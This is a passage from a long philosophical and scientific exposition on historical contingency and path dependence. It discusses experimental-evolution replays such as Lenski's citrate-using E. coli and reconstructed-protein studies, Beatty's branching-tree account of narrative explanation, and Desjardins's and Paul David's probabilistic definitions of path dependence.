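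Average size rises from 10 to 16, and researchers would attribute this shared change to adaptation. Chance is the variance within each group, which is 4 for both strains. The variance of the two group means is 32, but the means of three populations would differ a little by luck even if the strains were identical. With n populations in each group, the estimate therefore subtracts that part:

history = variance of group means − (variance within groups / n)

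This gives 32 − 4/3, or about 30.7, so in this example history matters much more than chance. If all the P populations had ended at 12 and all the Q populations at 20, chance would have had no effect, as with the two-well bowl. If each strain had produced sizes of 10, 16 and 22, chance would have had a large effect and history no detectable effect, as with the fair coin. P and Q began and ended 8 apart, so selection did not reduce the difference between them.

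Estimating both quantities requires several ancestors and several populations from each. Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, set out what simpler designs can detect:

| | One starting state | Several starting states |
|---|---|---|
| **One run from each** | Neither chance nor history | Whether the outcomes agree, but not why they differ if they do |
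| **Several runs from each** | Chance only | Chance and history separately |

### Parallel replays and historical difference experiments

In their 2018 review, Blount and colleagues distinguish experiments that correspond to Gould's two wordings of the replay. In a parallel replay experiment, identical populations evolve under identical conditions. Richard Lenski began the best-known one, which produced the citrate-feeding bacteria, in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. Researchers transfer 1 per cent of each population to fresh broth every day and freeze living samples every 500 generations.

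All twelve populations have evolved higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Many have mutations in the same genes, though rarely the same change to the DNA, and half have evolved much higher mutation rates. The same starting point has therefore led to similar fitness but different DNA. Other parallel replays have diverged more visibly. The review cites an experiment by Collins and Bell in which five populations of algae, all growing under raised carbon dioxide, adapted in two very different ways.

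A historical difference experiment has two phases. In the first, populations acquire different histories, either by evolving separately in the same conditions or by living in different environments. In the second, they all evolve in one shared environment, and researchers look for lasting effects of the earlier differences. This tests causal dependence. It also measures chance if each population from the first phase founds several populations in the second.

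Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies, of which 35 used parallel replays and 14 used historical differences. They tentatively concluded that populations with the same ancestor evolve in parallel more often than populations with different ancestors. Selection was less likely to make two lineages converge the longer they had been diverging and the more their environments had differed. They picked the studies for variety and did not attempt a formal meta-analysis, so the survey cannot show how common either kind of contingency is.

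### Anole lizards on four islands

The 1998 study by Losos and colleagues, in which Beatty found a slide from one sense of contingency to the other, compared the anole lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. According to a 2017 article in American Scientist, most species on these islands fall into a few types that suit particular habitats. For example, those that run along the ground have long legs and smaller toe pads, and those that live on twigs have short limbs and tails. Each type looks strikingly similar from island to island.

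Losos and colleagues found that lizards of one type on different islands are almost never close relatives. A twig anole's closest relatives are more often anoles of other types on its own island. This suggests that the same set of types evolved separately on each island, rather than each type evolving once and then spreading.

Each of the four islands provides one run of evolution from its own colonists. Because the islands produced similar types of lizard, the types probably did not depend much on differences between the colonists. The similarity is also indirect evidence against a large role for chance, which would be unlikely to produce the same pattern on four islands. Beatty's complaint would matter more if the islands had produced different lizards, because Losos and colleagues could not then have told whether the cause was different colonists or chance.

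The comparison covers only four islands, and every colonist was already an anole. It does not show what would have happened if another kind of lizard had arrived first. No one can rerun the colonisation of Jamaica to see how much the result varies.

### Fitness and cell size in bacteria

Travisano and colleagues (1995) used Lenski's populations to measure adaptation, chance and history together. After 2,000 generations on glucose, they took one clone from each of the twelve populations, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose.

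The twelve clones differed little in fitness on glucose but greatly on maltose. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that the populations' fitness changes varied about a hundred times more on maltose and lactose than on glucose. These differences built up while the bacteria were adapting to glucose and mattered only when the food changed.

Travisano and colleagues found that populations grown on maltose for 1,000 generations rapidly converged in fitness, whichever clone they came from. Adaptation accounted for most of the change in fitness, and history for little of the final variation. History and chance had a stronger influence on cell size, which was only weakly correlated with fitness, probably because selection directly reduces differences in fitness but has little effect on differences that hardly affect it.

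The 36 populations therefore gave different results for fitness and cell size. Results often differ in a similar way between an organism's traits and its genes, as the title of *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* indicates. Fitness does not always converge, either. Blount and colleagues cite work by Burch and Chao in which two closely related forms of a virus differed in their capacity for further adaptation because of their earlier evolution.

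A later study, *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, separated the effects of two kinds of history in *E. coli*. Researchers used four natural strains, whose differences represent deep history. To represent shallow history, they made three new versions of each strain, each with a different beneficial mutation. They put three replicates of all 16 strains in each of four environments, and the resulting 192 populations evolved for 2,000 generations. Both kinds of history affected fitness, but only shallow history did so in predictable patterns. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) extends work on *E. coli* to an environment with spatial structure and reports that history limited how far the bacteria diversified there.

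### Restarting the citrate bacteria

The broth in Lenski's experiment contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to do so. The ability may have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations may have made it easier to evolve in that population.

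In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested how a key innovation arose by restarting evolution from frozen samples. The 2018 review calls this an analytic replay and the closest approach to Gould's thought experiment. If the innovation required only one rare mutation, replays from early and late ancestors should succeed about equally often. If it also required earlier mutations, replays from late ancestors should succeed more often.

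The team ran thousands of replays using clones from 16 points in the population's history, and no replay that began before generation 20,000 produced citrate users. Blount also reports finding none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones were significantly more likely to evolve citrate use, though the rate remained very low.

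The citrate bacteria count as contingent in both senses because of these results, but the results do not show that the earlier mutations were strictly necessary. If each cell counts as an independent trial, no successes in N trials rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a probability above roughly 3/N. For the original ancestor that limit is about 4 in 10 trillion, so a smaller, nonzero probability remains possible.

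Later genetic work explains part of the difference by showing that the success of the citrate mutation depended on when it occurred. The ability arose when a copied stretch of DNA put a silent gene for importing citrate under the control of a switch that works in the presence of oxygen. According to the review, Leon and colleagues found that this change would have been slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, but that mutants with it could not have competed with the much fitter glucose specialists then spreading. Adaptation to glucose then made the change harmful. Further mutations between generations 10,000 and 29,000 made it slightly beneficial again, at a time when no strong competitors were spreading, and the new citrate users survived long enough to improve.

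Some critics attribute the long wait to the conditions of the experiment rather than to a need for preparatory mutations. Other researchers have since obtained more citrate users by selecting for them directly, although Blount and colleagues say this took prolonged and intense selection. Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute what the case shows about contingency in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, and note that no further citrate users have arisen in Lenski's experiment in another 20 years. The critics have a point, because an ability that is very hard to evolve in one regime may be much easier in another. But the replays kept the conditions the same and varied only the ancestor, so the conditions alone cannot explain why late ancestors did better. A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from a single population.

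A later extinction in the same population shows why the definition of "the same starting point" matters. Citrate users and non-users lived side by side until the non-users died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) replayed this period in *Replaying evolution to test the cause of extinction of one ecotype*, and the non-users survived every time. Because the non-users had also been too numerous to die out through ordinary random fluctuation, the researchers inferred that someone had accidentally disturbed the original experiment. Under Beatty's rule that the environment changes in the same way in every replay, a true replay would include the accident, and the non-users might die out every time. If they did, the extinction would depend on an earlier event but would not be an example of the unpredictability sense.

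### Replaying evolution from reconstructed proteins

Xie and colleagues ran several replicates from each of several ancestral proteins that had existed at very different times. The proteins belong to a family that helps control cell death by binding to partner proteins, including BID and NOXA. Early members of the family bound both, but one branch later lost the ability to bind NOXA. The researchers inferred the sequences of the ancient proteins from those of living animals and made genes for them.

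The researchers put each gene into a virus that infects bacteria, and arranged for the virus to spread well only if its protein had the binding they wanted. Of the six starting proteins, two were human and four were reconstructions. Three had to lose NOXA binding and three had to gain it. They ran four replicates of each for four days, or about a hundred rounds of viral replication.

All 24 runs achieved the required binding, but through different mutations. Of the 100 changes to the proteins that became reasonably common in at least one run, 73 appeared in only one run. Two runs from the same starting protein differed, on average, in 78 per cent of the changes they acquired. Runs that started from different proteins but faced the same selection differed in 92 per cent.

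To compare chance with history, Xie and colleagues used the probability that two randomly chosen variants differ at a variable site. They calculated it within single runs (Vr), among runs from the same protein (Vg) and among runs from different proteins (Vt). These are related by

Vt / Vr = (Vg / Vr) × (Vt / Vg).

The ratio Vg/Vr measures chance and averaged about 1.3, while Vt/Vg measures history and averaged about 1.8. Together, chance and history multiplied variation by about 2.4. The effect of history grew as the starting proteins became more distantly related, while the effect of chance stayed about the same. Across the span of animal evolution, history increased variation by about 100 per cent, three times as much as chance did.

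To find out why history mattered, the researchers transferred the successful sets of mutations into other starting proteins that had faced the same selection. Eleven of the 12 transfers failed because changes that had accumulated between one protein and the next had altered the effects of the new mutations. The example of the clashing mutations shows the same kind of interaction.

The experiment also helps answer the objection that an outcome can depend on an earlier state that was itself bound to occur. Runs from the same ancestor acquired different mutations, and differences between proteins changed which later mutations would work. If evolution in nature was similar, chance produced at least some of the differences that later outcomes depended on. Xie and colleagues add that without chance, lineages with a common ancestor would all take the same steps, though this holds only if they face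 the same conditions.

In the paper's title, the "necessity" that is erased concerns sequences, since every run evolved the binding it was selected for. But history could affect function too. In a further test, the researchers selected for binding to NOXA but not BID, a combination that had never evolved in nature. Human MCL-1, one of the six starting proteins, evolved it easily. Like MCL-1, two laboratory-evolved variants of human BCL-2 initially bound both partners, but viruses carrying them died out under the same selection.

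The estimates may not apply to evolution in nature. Large populations, strong selection and high mutation rates probably made the runs more repeatable than natural evolution. But the proteins had to work with only two partners, and inside bacteria, so more combinations of mutations may have worked than would in an animal cell. The study also covers a single protein family. And although up to about a billion years of evolution separated the starting proteins, each run lasted only four days. The experiment can measure how the distant past affects the next hundred rounds of replication, but it cannot show whether runs that began differently would converge over millions of years.

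## Contingent turning points and narrative explanation

Laboratory experiments can repeat a stretch of evolution many times, but historians and palaeontologists usually have a single run to explain, and they often explain it with a narrative. In *What are narratives good for?*, Beatty (2016) argues that contingency makes a narrative worth telling, because he thinks narratives are especially good at explaining outcomes that might not have come about.

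In this later work he calls an event contingent per se if it might not have happened or might have happened differently. He calls it contingent *upon* an earlier event if it depended on that event, which is the same as the causal-dependence sense.

### A tree of possible histories

Beatty pictures possible histories as a branching tree. *Historicity and explanation* (Ereshefsky and Turner 2019) gives a simple version. After an event A, either B1 or B2 can happen, and after B1, either C1 or C2 can happen. Suppose actual history runs from A through B1 to C1. B1 is contingent per se, because B2 might have happened instead. C1 is contingent upon B1, provided no branch leads from B2 to C1. C1 is also contingent per se, because C2 might have followed B1.

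In Gould's case, A could be the Burgess fauna before the extinctions, B1 the survival of *Pikaia*'s lineage, and B2 its loss. C1 would be the evolution of vertebrates, and C2 a history in which the lineage survived but never produced vertebrates. Anyone who calls this survival a turning point claims both that the lineage might have died out and that vertebrates would not have evolved without it.

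At each turning point, a narrator can report what happened and allude to what could have happened instead. Someone who knew only the starting point could not have worked out the outcome, and has to learn which branch was taken. By contrast, nobody needs to know a marble's route to explain why it ended up at the bottom of a bowl, because any route would have led there. Beatty uses the role of turning points in narratives to argue against a common view that narratives leave no room for chance.

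In his essay for *Extinct*, Beatty lists events from *It's a Wonderful Life* that fit this pattern. George Bailey happens to be there when his little brother falls through the ice, and saves him. He gets an ear infection from the cold, and the damage to his hearing later keeps him out of the war, so he stays home and keeps the family savings and loan going. Any of these events might not have happened, and the town's later history depended on each of them. A summary that jumped from George's birth to the survival of the savings and loan would leave out the events that connect them.

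Beatty also uses this pair of requirements to criticise Gould's account of historical explanation, in which a chain of stages runs from A to E and E depends on every earlier stage. Beatty objects that this account covers only dependence and omits whether any of the stages might have failed to happen. A row of five dominoes fits Gould's description, since the last one falls only if the other four do. But once the first has fallen, the rest are bound to follow, and a report of each fall would tell an informed reader nothing new. Ereshefsky and Turner agree that Gould's passage is only about dependence. The criticism is fair to the passage but not to Gould's whole view, since he also describes survival among the Burgess animals as a lottery, in which different animals might have survived.

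### Contingency per se and the unpredictability sense

Contingency per se is close to, but not quite the same as, Beatty's 2006 unpredictability sense. B1 is contingent per se because A can also lead to B2, so A is not sufficient for B1.

The 2006 definition includes a starting point, but the words "per se" misleadingly suggest that an event can be contingent without one. Contingency is relative to the point where the replay begins, which is A in the tree.

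The later term also applies to every event along the way, not just the outcome. For example, when the benefits of two mutations add up, the order in which they arise may be contingent per se, but the outcome is not contingent upon that order.

Beatty's later account also allows a wider range of alternatives. In the tree, the environment no longer has to be the same in every replay, as it did in his 2006 account. Ereshefsky and Turner quote a manuscript by Beatty, Crawford and the philosopher Eric Desjardins in which the alternative to the actual past must be historically possible, not merely logically or physically possible. The impact of the asteroid that struck in the age of dinosaurs can therefore be a turning point if the asteroid might really have missed.

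Beatty later connected contingency more closely with indeterminism than he had in 2006. The joint manuscript claims that history "only really matters in an indeterministic world".

### Narratives in a deterministic world

Ereshefsky and Turner think this wrongly makes the value of narrative depend on indeterminism. People want narratives because they do not know how an outcome came about, and people in a deterministic world could be just as ignorant. They could not calculate the present from the complete state of the world a century ago, so they would still need to find out what happened in between. An account of narrative can therefore be neutral about determinism. Ereshefsky and Turner add that Gould himself distinguished contingency from a mixture of determinism and randomness.

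This objection is partly mistaken. Beatty's example of what is not worth narrating is a deterministic world in which the reader already knows the laws of nature and all the relevant initial conditions. It does not imply that narratives would be useless to readers who lack that knowledge. Beatty's view also concerns more than what readers know. A narrator who presents B2 as a path not taken is making a claim about the world, namely that B2 was possible. Readers' ignorance cannot make that claim true, though it can explain why they need to learn that B1 happened.

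The best defence of Beatty is to describe A as coarsely as historians do, so that A is compatible with both B1 and B2 even in a deterministic world. Ereshefsky and Turner allow for something similar in the case of a coin toss. Beatty would then have to give up the claim that history matters only in an indeterministic world, but he could keep the branching tree.

Swaim (2021), in *What Is Narrative Possibility?*, instead treats narrative possibility as a relation between the subject of a narrative and its environment. He argues that this identifies the relevant possibilities better than either a metaphysical or an epistemological approach.

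### Narratives of probable outcomes

Beatty also links narratives to unpredictability, arguing that we need a narrative when we don't otherwise know what will happen next. Ereshefsky and Turner reply that historians explain highly probable outcomes too. They take their examples from Sterelny (2016), who asks in *Contingency and History* why some courses of events in human history are robust and others fragile.

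Sterelny distinguishes robust process explanations from actual sequence explanations, which trace the particular events that led to an outcome. In a robust process explanation, the outcome results from processes across a whole population, working through institutions that limit and bias what people decide, and does not depend on the decisions of particular people. One of his examples is Peter Turchin's theory of the "secular cycle", on which all empires go through cycles of chronic instability. If Turchin is right, the instability is predictable, although the process that produces it is complicated and has many stages.

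An outcome can be probable and still depend on turning points. If B1 follows A with a probability of 0.99, C1 follows B1 with a probability of 0.99, and C1 cannot follow B2, then the probability of C1 given A is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. C1 is unsurprising, but either event might have failed to happen, and C1 depended on B1. Beatty could therefore drop unpredictability and keep both kinds of contingency. Desjardins does much the same in his account of path dependence, which sets no threshold of probability.

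Suppose, by contrast, that the process is robust, with B1 and B2 equally likely and C1 following either of them with a probability of 0.98. The probability of C1 is again 0.98, but now it makes no difference which of the two happened, so a narrative that presented B1 as a turning point would be misleading.

A defender of Beatty might answer that an explanation like Turchin's is not a narrative. Currie and Sterelny, in *In defence of story-telling*, define a narrative as a candidate explanation of a particular causal trajectory that is of interest in its own right. A theory about all empires meets that definition only when someone uses it to explain what happened to a particular empire. They also mention that Sterelny has elsewhere identified narrative with explanations that have particular modal properties (concerning what could or would have happened), so it is unclear whether he would call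 all his robust cases narratives.

Currie and Sterelny, who disagree with Beatty, have an example that is harder to dismiss. They think a narrative of the origins of the First World War could aim to show that the war was inevitable, perhaps by tracing how several pressures hit the European political system together early in the twentieth century. Such a narrative would explain, stage by stage, why one particular war came. Beatty could reply that a reader who knew enough about Europe in 1900 would not need it. But no reader knows that much, and even a reader who had expected a war might not understand how the pressures combined to cause it.

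### Initial conditions and laws

Ereshefsky and Turner also argue that contingency is not enough to make an explanation historical. Their example is copper dissolving in sulphuric acid. The philosopher Carl Hempel would explain this by citing an initial condition, that someone put the copper in the acid, and a law, that copper generally dissolves in that acid. Philosophers call this a covering-law explanation and usually contrast it with a narrative. Yet the dissolving was contingent upon someone putting the copper in the acid, and that act was contingent per se, since she might not have done it.

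Beatty could reply that the copper was bound to dissolve once it was in the acid, so the tree has only one turning point, whereas a narrative follows a series of them. But the same problem arises with two turning points. Suppose someone puts a radioactive sample next to a detector, which may or may not click in the next minute. She might not have put it there, the detector would not have clicked without it (ignoring background radiation), and it might not have clicked even with it. This example has every feature of the path from A through B1 to C1, but hardly anyone would call it a history.

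It would be better to say that explanations can be more or less historical, and that these examples are among the least historical. Ereshefsky and Turner come close to saying this. They complain that Beatty and Desjardins count explanations from an initial condition as historical, but later describe such explanations as weak historical ones.

### Central subjects and trajectories

Ereshefsky and Turner think that something besides contingency holds a historical narrative together, and they illustrate this with an invented story that has only the contingency. Ada runs for a train and catches it. Her shopping bag reminds another passenger, Benson, that he needs groceries, so he gets off at the next stop and puts some apples in his basket. Cecilia sees him and decides to buy apples too. Each event might not have happened, and Cecilia's purchase depended on the others, but the events are only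 a sequence and don't hold together as a historical narrative.

Their alternative draws on philosophers of history from the 1950s to the 1970s, including W. B. Gallie, Arthur Danto and David Hull. On this view, a historical narrative follows a central subject, which persists through the events and has a definite location in space and time. The subject can be a person, a society, a species or a lineage of traits.

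In one of their examples, the central subject is the Hawaiian archipelago. The Pacific plate, a section of the Earth's outer shell, drifts north-west over a hot spot in the mantle, and undersea eruptions above the hot spot build islands one after another. Kauai, the oldest of the five major islands, formed about five million years ago, and Oahu about three million years ago. The island of Hawaii, at the eastern end, is about 400,000 years old and still growing. The islands lie in a line because the plate has moved while the hot spot has stayed nearly still. Hawaii is the largest because it has had the least time to erode and sink.

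The events in a narrative must also follow a trajectory, so that each stage brings the reader closer to the outcome. Ereshefsky and Turner illustrate this with the biologist Sean Carroll's account of why insects have two pairs of wings. The wings descend from the gills of ancient aquatic crustaceans, and early ancestors had appendages on all the segments of the trunk. New Hox genes, which regulate how the body develops, suppressed these appendages at the tail end, then on the abdomen, and finally confined the wings to the thorax. A narrative that only traces wings back to gills is weak. It becomes stronger as it adds the steps in between and shows how the outcome depended on them.

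People can usually recognise such a trajectory only in retrospect. When a small population becomes isolated from the rest of its species, nobody can yet know whether a new species has begun to form, because that depends on what happens later. Danto made this point in the 1960s, and *Essentially narrative explanations* (Roth 2017) is among the later works that emphasise it. Being recognisable only in retrospect is different from being unpredictable. People in the early 1900s could not have predicted that war would break out in 1914, but even a chronicler who saw it break out could not sensibly have written that World War I had just begun.

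The story about the apples may also be unsatisfying because it lacks an outcome that anyone cares about. If Cecilia's apples had contained a fatal poison, the same chain of accidents would be a good explanation of her death, even though she appears only at the end and the events have no common direction. *Narrative Explanation and Non-Epistemic Value* (Turner and AboHamad 2023) compares Beatty's account with Ereshefsky and Turner's and finds that values other than the pursuit of knowledge typically play a role in both.

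Hindsight can also mislead, because a narrator who knows the ending can select the events that led to it and make history seem to have been heading there all along. Beatty guards against this by attending to the paths not taken. Ereshefsky and Turner need those paths too, because they hold that a narrative is stronger when it shows more clearly which path events took through many branching possibilities. They also want it to emphasise how later stages depended on earlier ones. In effect, they keep causal dependence as part of a good narrative but drop the requirement that the events be contingent per se.

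### Whether narrative explanation needs contingency

The Hawaiian case is good evidence that a narrative explanation does not require contingency per se. The account of how the islands formed explains why they lie in a line, even though a line was to be expected given the hot spot and the drift of the plate. Contingency is not sufficient for one either, as the radioactive sample shows.

Contingency favours narrative explanation, and Beatty's claim that narratives are "especially good" for contingent outcomes requires no more than this. A reader who knows enough can replace the story with a law or a general process if the starting point settles the outcome. But when the outcome depended on events that the starting point did not settle, a full explanation has to include those events, so a law applied to the starting point cannot replace the story.

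A narrative can be accurate about everything that happened and still be wrong about what else could have happened. The fact that history went from A through B1 to C1 does not show that B2 was possible, or that B2 would have ruled out C1. Researchers could test such claims about the citrate bacteria by replaying evolution from frozen ancestors. Historians of 1914 have to argue for their alternatives by comparing other crises and using what they know about how people and institutions behave.

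## Path dependence as a condition on probabilities

Beatty's tree of possible histories shows which branches were open, but not how probable each one was. Desjardins, who has written several papers with him, adds the probabilities. Ereshefsky and Turner quote three conditions from a 2011 paper in which he sets out when history matters to an outcome:

1. More than one past state was possible.
2. More than one outcome was possible.
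3. The probability of a given outcome changes with the history that has occurred.

If a path is the sequence of events up to some point, the third condition says that, for at least two possible paths,

P(O | path 1) ≠ P(O | path 2).

An outcome that meets all three conditions is path dependent. Ereshefsky and Turner match the second condition to contingency per se, a later concept related to Beatty's unpredictability sense. They match the third to his causal-dependence sense, though the third is more permissive because Desjardins requires only that the outcome become more or less likely.

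The second condition is redundant because it follows from the first and third. If each of two paths had some chance of occurring, and O is more probable after one than after the other, then the overall probability of O lies strictly between those two probabilities and cannot be 0 or 1. Wong credits the second condition with ruling out inevitable outcomes, but the first and third already do so. This is why Desjardins's account avoids the objection that an outcome can depend on an earlier event and still be inevitable. If someone always releases the marble on the right side of a two-well bowl, only one past state is possible, so the marble's resting place is not path dependent.

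### Initial states, paths and the order of events

Desjardins distinguishes dependence on an initial state from dependence on the path that follows it. In *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, Ereshefsky (2014) illustrates the first with a man exposed to radiation at Chernobyl. The probability that he dies from the exposure depends largely on the dose he received. With path dependence, the probability also depends on later events and their order.

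Suppose someone stocks a lake with trout and pike, a year apart. If the trout go in first, they have time to breed, and the probability that the lake still has trout ten years later is 0.7. If the pike go in first, they eat most of the young trout, and the probability is 0.2. The lake is the same at the start and both histories contain the same two events, so only the order can account for the difference. In a similar example from Wong, the outcome has a probability of 0.27 if two mutations occur in one order and 0.1 if they occur in the other.

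Ereshefsky and Turner say that a path has changed only if at least two of its events have changed, one of which can be the initial condition. Swapping the order of two events meets this test. But the test seems too strict for a history with a fixed initial state and a single intermediate step, since changing that step can change the probability of everything after it.

The distinction also depends on where the history begins, so path dependence relative to one starting point can be initial-state dependence relative to a later one. Someone who knew exactly which fish were in the lake just after the second stocking would not also need to know the order of stocking. If the history began at that point, the trout's survival would depend on the initial state.

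### Three trees

Each tree in the table starts at S0, goes to S1 or S2, and ends at S3 or S4. The first is Wong's example of path independence. The other two illustrate weak and strong path dependence with made-up numbers.

| Tree | Probabilities of S1 and S2 | Probability of S3 after S1 | Probability of S3 after S2 | Overall probability of S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path independent | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
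| Weakly path dependent | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Strongly path dependent | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the first tree, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, but the first step has no effect on it. The tree meets the first two conditions but fails the third. S3 might not have happened, so it is contingent in the unpredictability sense, but it is not path dependent.

Four in five of the histories that reach S3 in this tree go through S1, but this reflects only how often S1 occurs, not any dependence of S3 on S1. Wong points out that Desjardins's wording of the third condition is ambiguous here, and resolves the ambiguity by comparing the probability of S3 given S1 with its probability given S2.

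Ereshefsky and Turner's illustration is less clear. They take a tree in which C1 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and lower the probability of the first branch to 0.2, which lowers that of C1 to 0.1. This changes how likely the path was, whereas the third condition compares what follows from different paths. C1 is still path dependent in their tree, but because it can follow B1 and not B2.

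### Degrees of path dependence

According to Wong, Desjardins ranks path dependence in three ways. An outcome is more path dependent if the alternatives to it are very different, if few paths lead to it, or if the conditional probabilities differ greatly. The first way requires a measure of similarity between outcomes. The second requires counting paths, and the count depends on how finely we divide them, since one path through a mutation becomes two if we distinguish morning from afternoon mutations.

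The third ranking, on which Desjardins concentrates, could compare the probabilities of S3 and S4 after the same step, or the probability of S3 after S1 with its probability after S2. Both comparisons give the same ranking in the weak and strong trees. The second is the right one, because if S3 had a probability of 0.9 after either step, the first would show a large difference even though the process is not path dependent at all.

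Wong suggests that the best measure would be entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty. Its unit is the bit. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit before the toss, and a result that is certain has an entropy of zero. If an outcome has a probability p and the only alternative has a probability 1 − p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

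The following calculation does not come from Desjardins or Wong. In all three trees, S3 and S4 are equally likely at the start, so the final outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. In the weak tree, whichever first step is taken, one outcome then has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The entropy is now 0.97 bits, so the first step removes about 0.03 bits of uncertainty. In the strong tree, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the first step removes about 0.53 bits. In Wong's path-independent tree, the first step removes no uncertainty.

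These figures count against Wong's suggestion that more entropy means more contingency. The entropy of the final outcome is the same in all three trees, and the entropy left after the first step is higher in the weak tree than in the strong one. A better measure is the reduction in entropy from the first step, which information theorists call mutual information.

Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the outcome provides as much information about the first step, on average, as learning the first step provides about the outcome. In the strong tree, learning that the path ended at S3 raises the probability that it went through S1 from 0.5 to 0.9. In Wong's tree, learning the outcome leaves that probability at 0.8. The outcome there is like Beatty's marble at the bottom of the bowl, whose position gives no information about where it started.

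This fits an idea in Cyr Desjardins's doctoral thesis, *Historicity in biology* (2009). Desjardins holds that historical processes are distinguished above all by preserving information about earlier states, and that they can do this only if their outcomes can diverge and depend causally on what came before.

Mutual information has its own drawback, which is that a low value can mean either that the first step makes little difference to the outcome or that the step was hardly in doubt. Suppose the second step of the strong tree stays the same, but S1 now has a probability of 0.99. The first step then carries only about 0.025 bits of information about the outcome, slightly less than in the weak tree. Its result still makes as much difference to the outcome as before, but it is almost always S1. Comparing the conditional probabilities directly distinguishes the two cases.

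### Path dependence in economics

The term is also common in economics, largely because of the economic historian Paul David, who wrote about how QWERTY became the standard layout for typewriter keyboards. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, calls a process path dependent if its asymptotic distribution, the long-run probabilities of its possible states, depends on its own history. This definition excludes ergodic processes, in which the influence of past states eventually disappears.

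The marble drawing that illustrated genetic drift, in which each draw sets the colours of the next jar, is path dependent by this definition. If the first draw of ten has seven red marbles, the probability that red eventually takes over is 0.7, and if it has three, the probability is 0.3. But if the person drawing also occasionally repaints a marble of either colour in the other, neither colour can disappear for good. The process is then ergodic, because after enough draws the result of the first one no longer affects the odds.

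The odds for each draw depend only on what is in the current jar, not on how it got there. Probability theorists call such a process a Markov chain, and sometimes reserve "path dependent" for processes whose next step depends on more than the current state. David finds that usage confusing, because a Markov chain can still have path-dependent outcomes if it has two or more states it cannot leave.

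Wong reads David's definition more loosely, as requiring only that earlier steps change the probabilities of later ones. He objects that a process could then count as path dependent even if it had only one possible final outcome. In his example, the first step affects which intermediate state comes next, but every path ends at O1. O1 is not path dependent by Desjardins's conditions, because it is the only possible outcome.

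The objection works against the loose definition but probably not against David's. Wong quotes him with an ellipsis where the 2000 text has the word "asymptotic". That word matters because, if every path ends at O1, the asymptotic, or long-run, distribution is the same whatever happened on the way. David explicitly counts processes that are sure to converge on one stable equilibrium as path independent, and he describes a random process with a single inescapable end state as "pre-destined".

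More importantly, David's definition concerns the long run, while Desjardins's conditions can apply to an outcome at any stated time. With occasional repainting, the colours in the tenth jar may still depend on the first draw, even though those in the ten-thousandth do not. The fitness of the bacteria that Travisano and colleagues moved to maltose converged, so anyone claiming that it depended on history would also need to specify when.

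David also rejects some common claims about path dependence that he finds in the work of the economists S. J. Liebowitz and S. E. Margolis. They associated it with chaos, but David replies that chaos is a property of deterministic systems, while path dependence is a property of probabilistic processes. He also denies that path-dependent processes must be unpredictable or inefficient. *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, although both may arise from the same features of a system.

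### Irreversibility

People often associate path dependence with irreversibility, which means that returning to an earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult. Desjardins's thesis lists the two as separate notions. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy, which hosts his research, also lists his 2011 paper *Reflexions on Path Dependence and Irreversibility*.

In the jar example, irreversibility and path dependence can each occur without the other. If the person drawing repaints blue marbles red but never red ones blue, every run eventually reaches a jar that is all red and stays red. That outcome is irreversible but not path dependent. If she repaints in both directions, no state is irreversible, but the contents of the early jars still depend on the first draw. Without repainting, the process has both properties, because it can get stuck at either all red or all blue.

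Irreversibility therefore affects how long path dependence lasts. In the jars, an early draw can influence the result permanently only if there are states from which the process cannot return. David makes a similar point about evolution. He treats the origin of a new species as irreversible and argues that branching processes with such events never become independent of their history.

Discover's *The arc of evolutionary genetics may be irreversible* quotes a study of the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein through which vertebrates respond to certain hormones. The researchers reconstructed ancestral versions of the gene and found that the path by which the protein had acquired its new function "soon became inaccessible to reverse exploration". This irreversibility alone is not evidence of path dependence, because a protein might be unable to evolve back and still have been bound to reach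 the same function by any route. Showing path dependence would also require evidence that another route would have led to a different outcome or made the same function less likely.

### Species as path-dependent entities

Ereshefsky applies the idea to what makes something a species, in reply to the philosophers Michael Devitt and Crawford Elder. They ask what distinguishes the founders of a new species from its parent species. The founders usually fall within the same range of genes and traits as their relatives, so Devitt and Elder conclude that ancestry alone cannot define a species and that some intrinsic difference must also exist.

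Ereshefsky answers that the difference lies in what happens afterwards. His argument has two premises:

1. Species are independent lineages.
2. Later events on a branch, and not the initial split, settle whether it is an independent lineage.

He concludes that species are path-dependent. In the most widely accepted model, speciation begins when a population becomes geographically isolated and ends when its members can no longer produce fertile offspring with the parent species. Barriers to interbreeding often arise as by-products of other adaptations. Among some of Darwin's finches, for example, beaks suited to different foods also produce different mating calls.

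Polyploidy seems to be a counterexample because it appears to produce a new species in a single step. The offspring have extra sets of chromosomes and cannot produce viable young with the parent stock. But Ereshefsky cites evidence that most such lineages fail, because their members keep mating with the parent stock and waste their reproductive effort. To survive, a lineage must become asexual or evolve something that prevents these matings, and either takes time.

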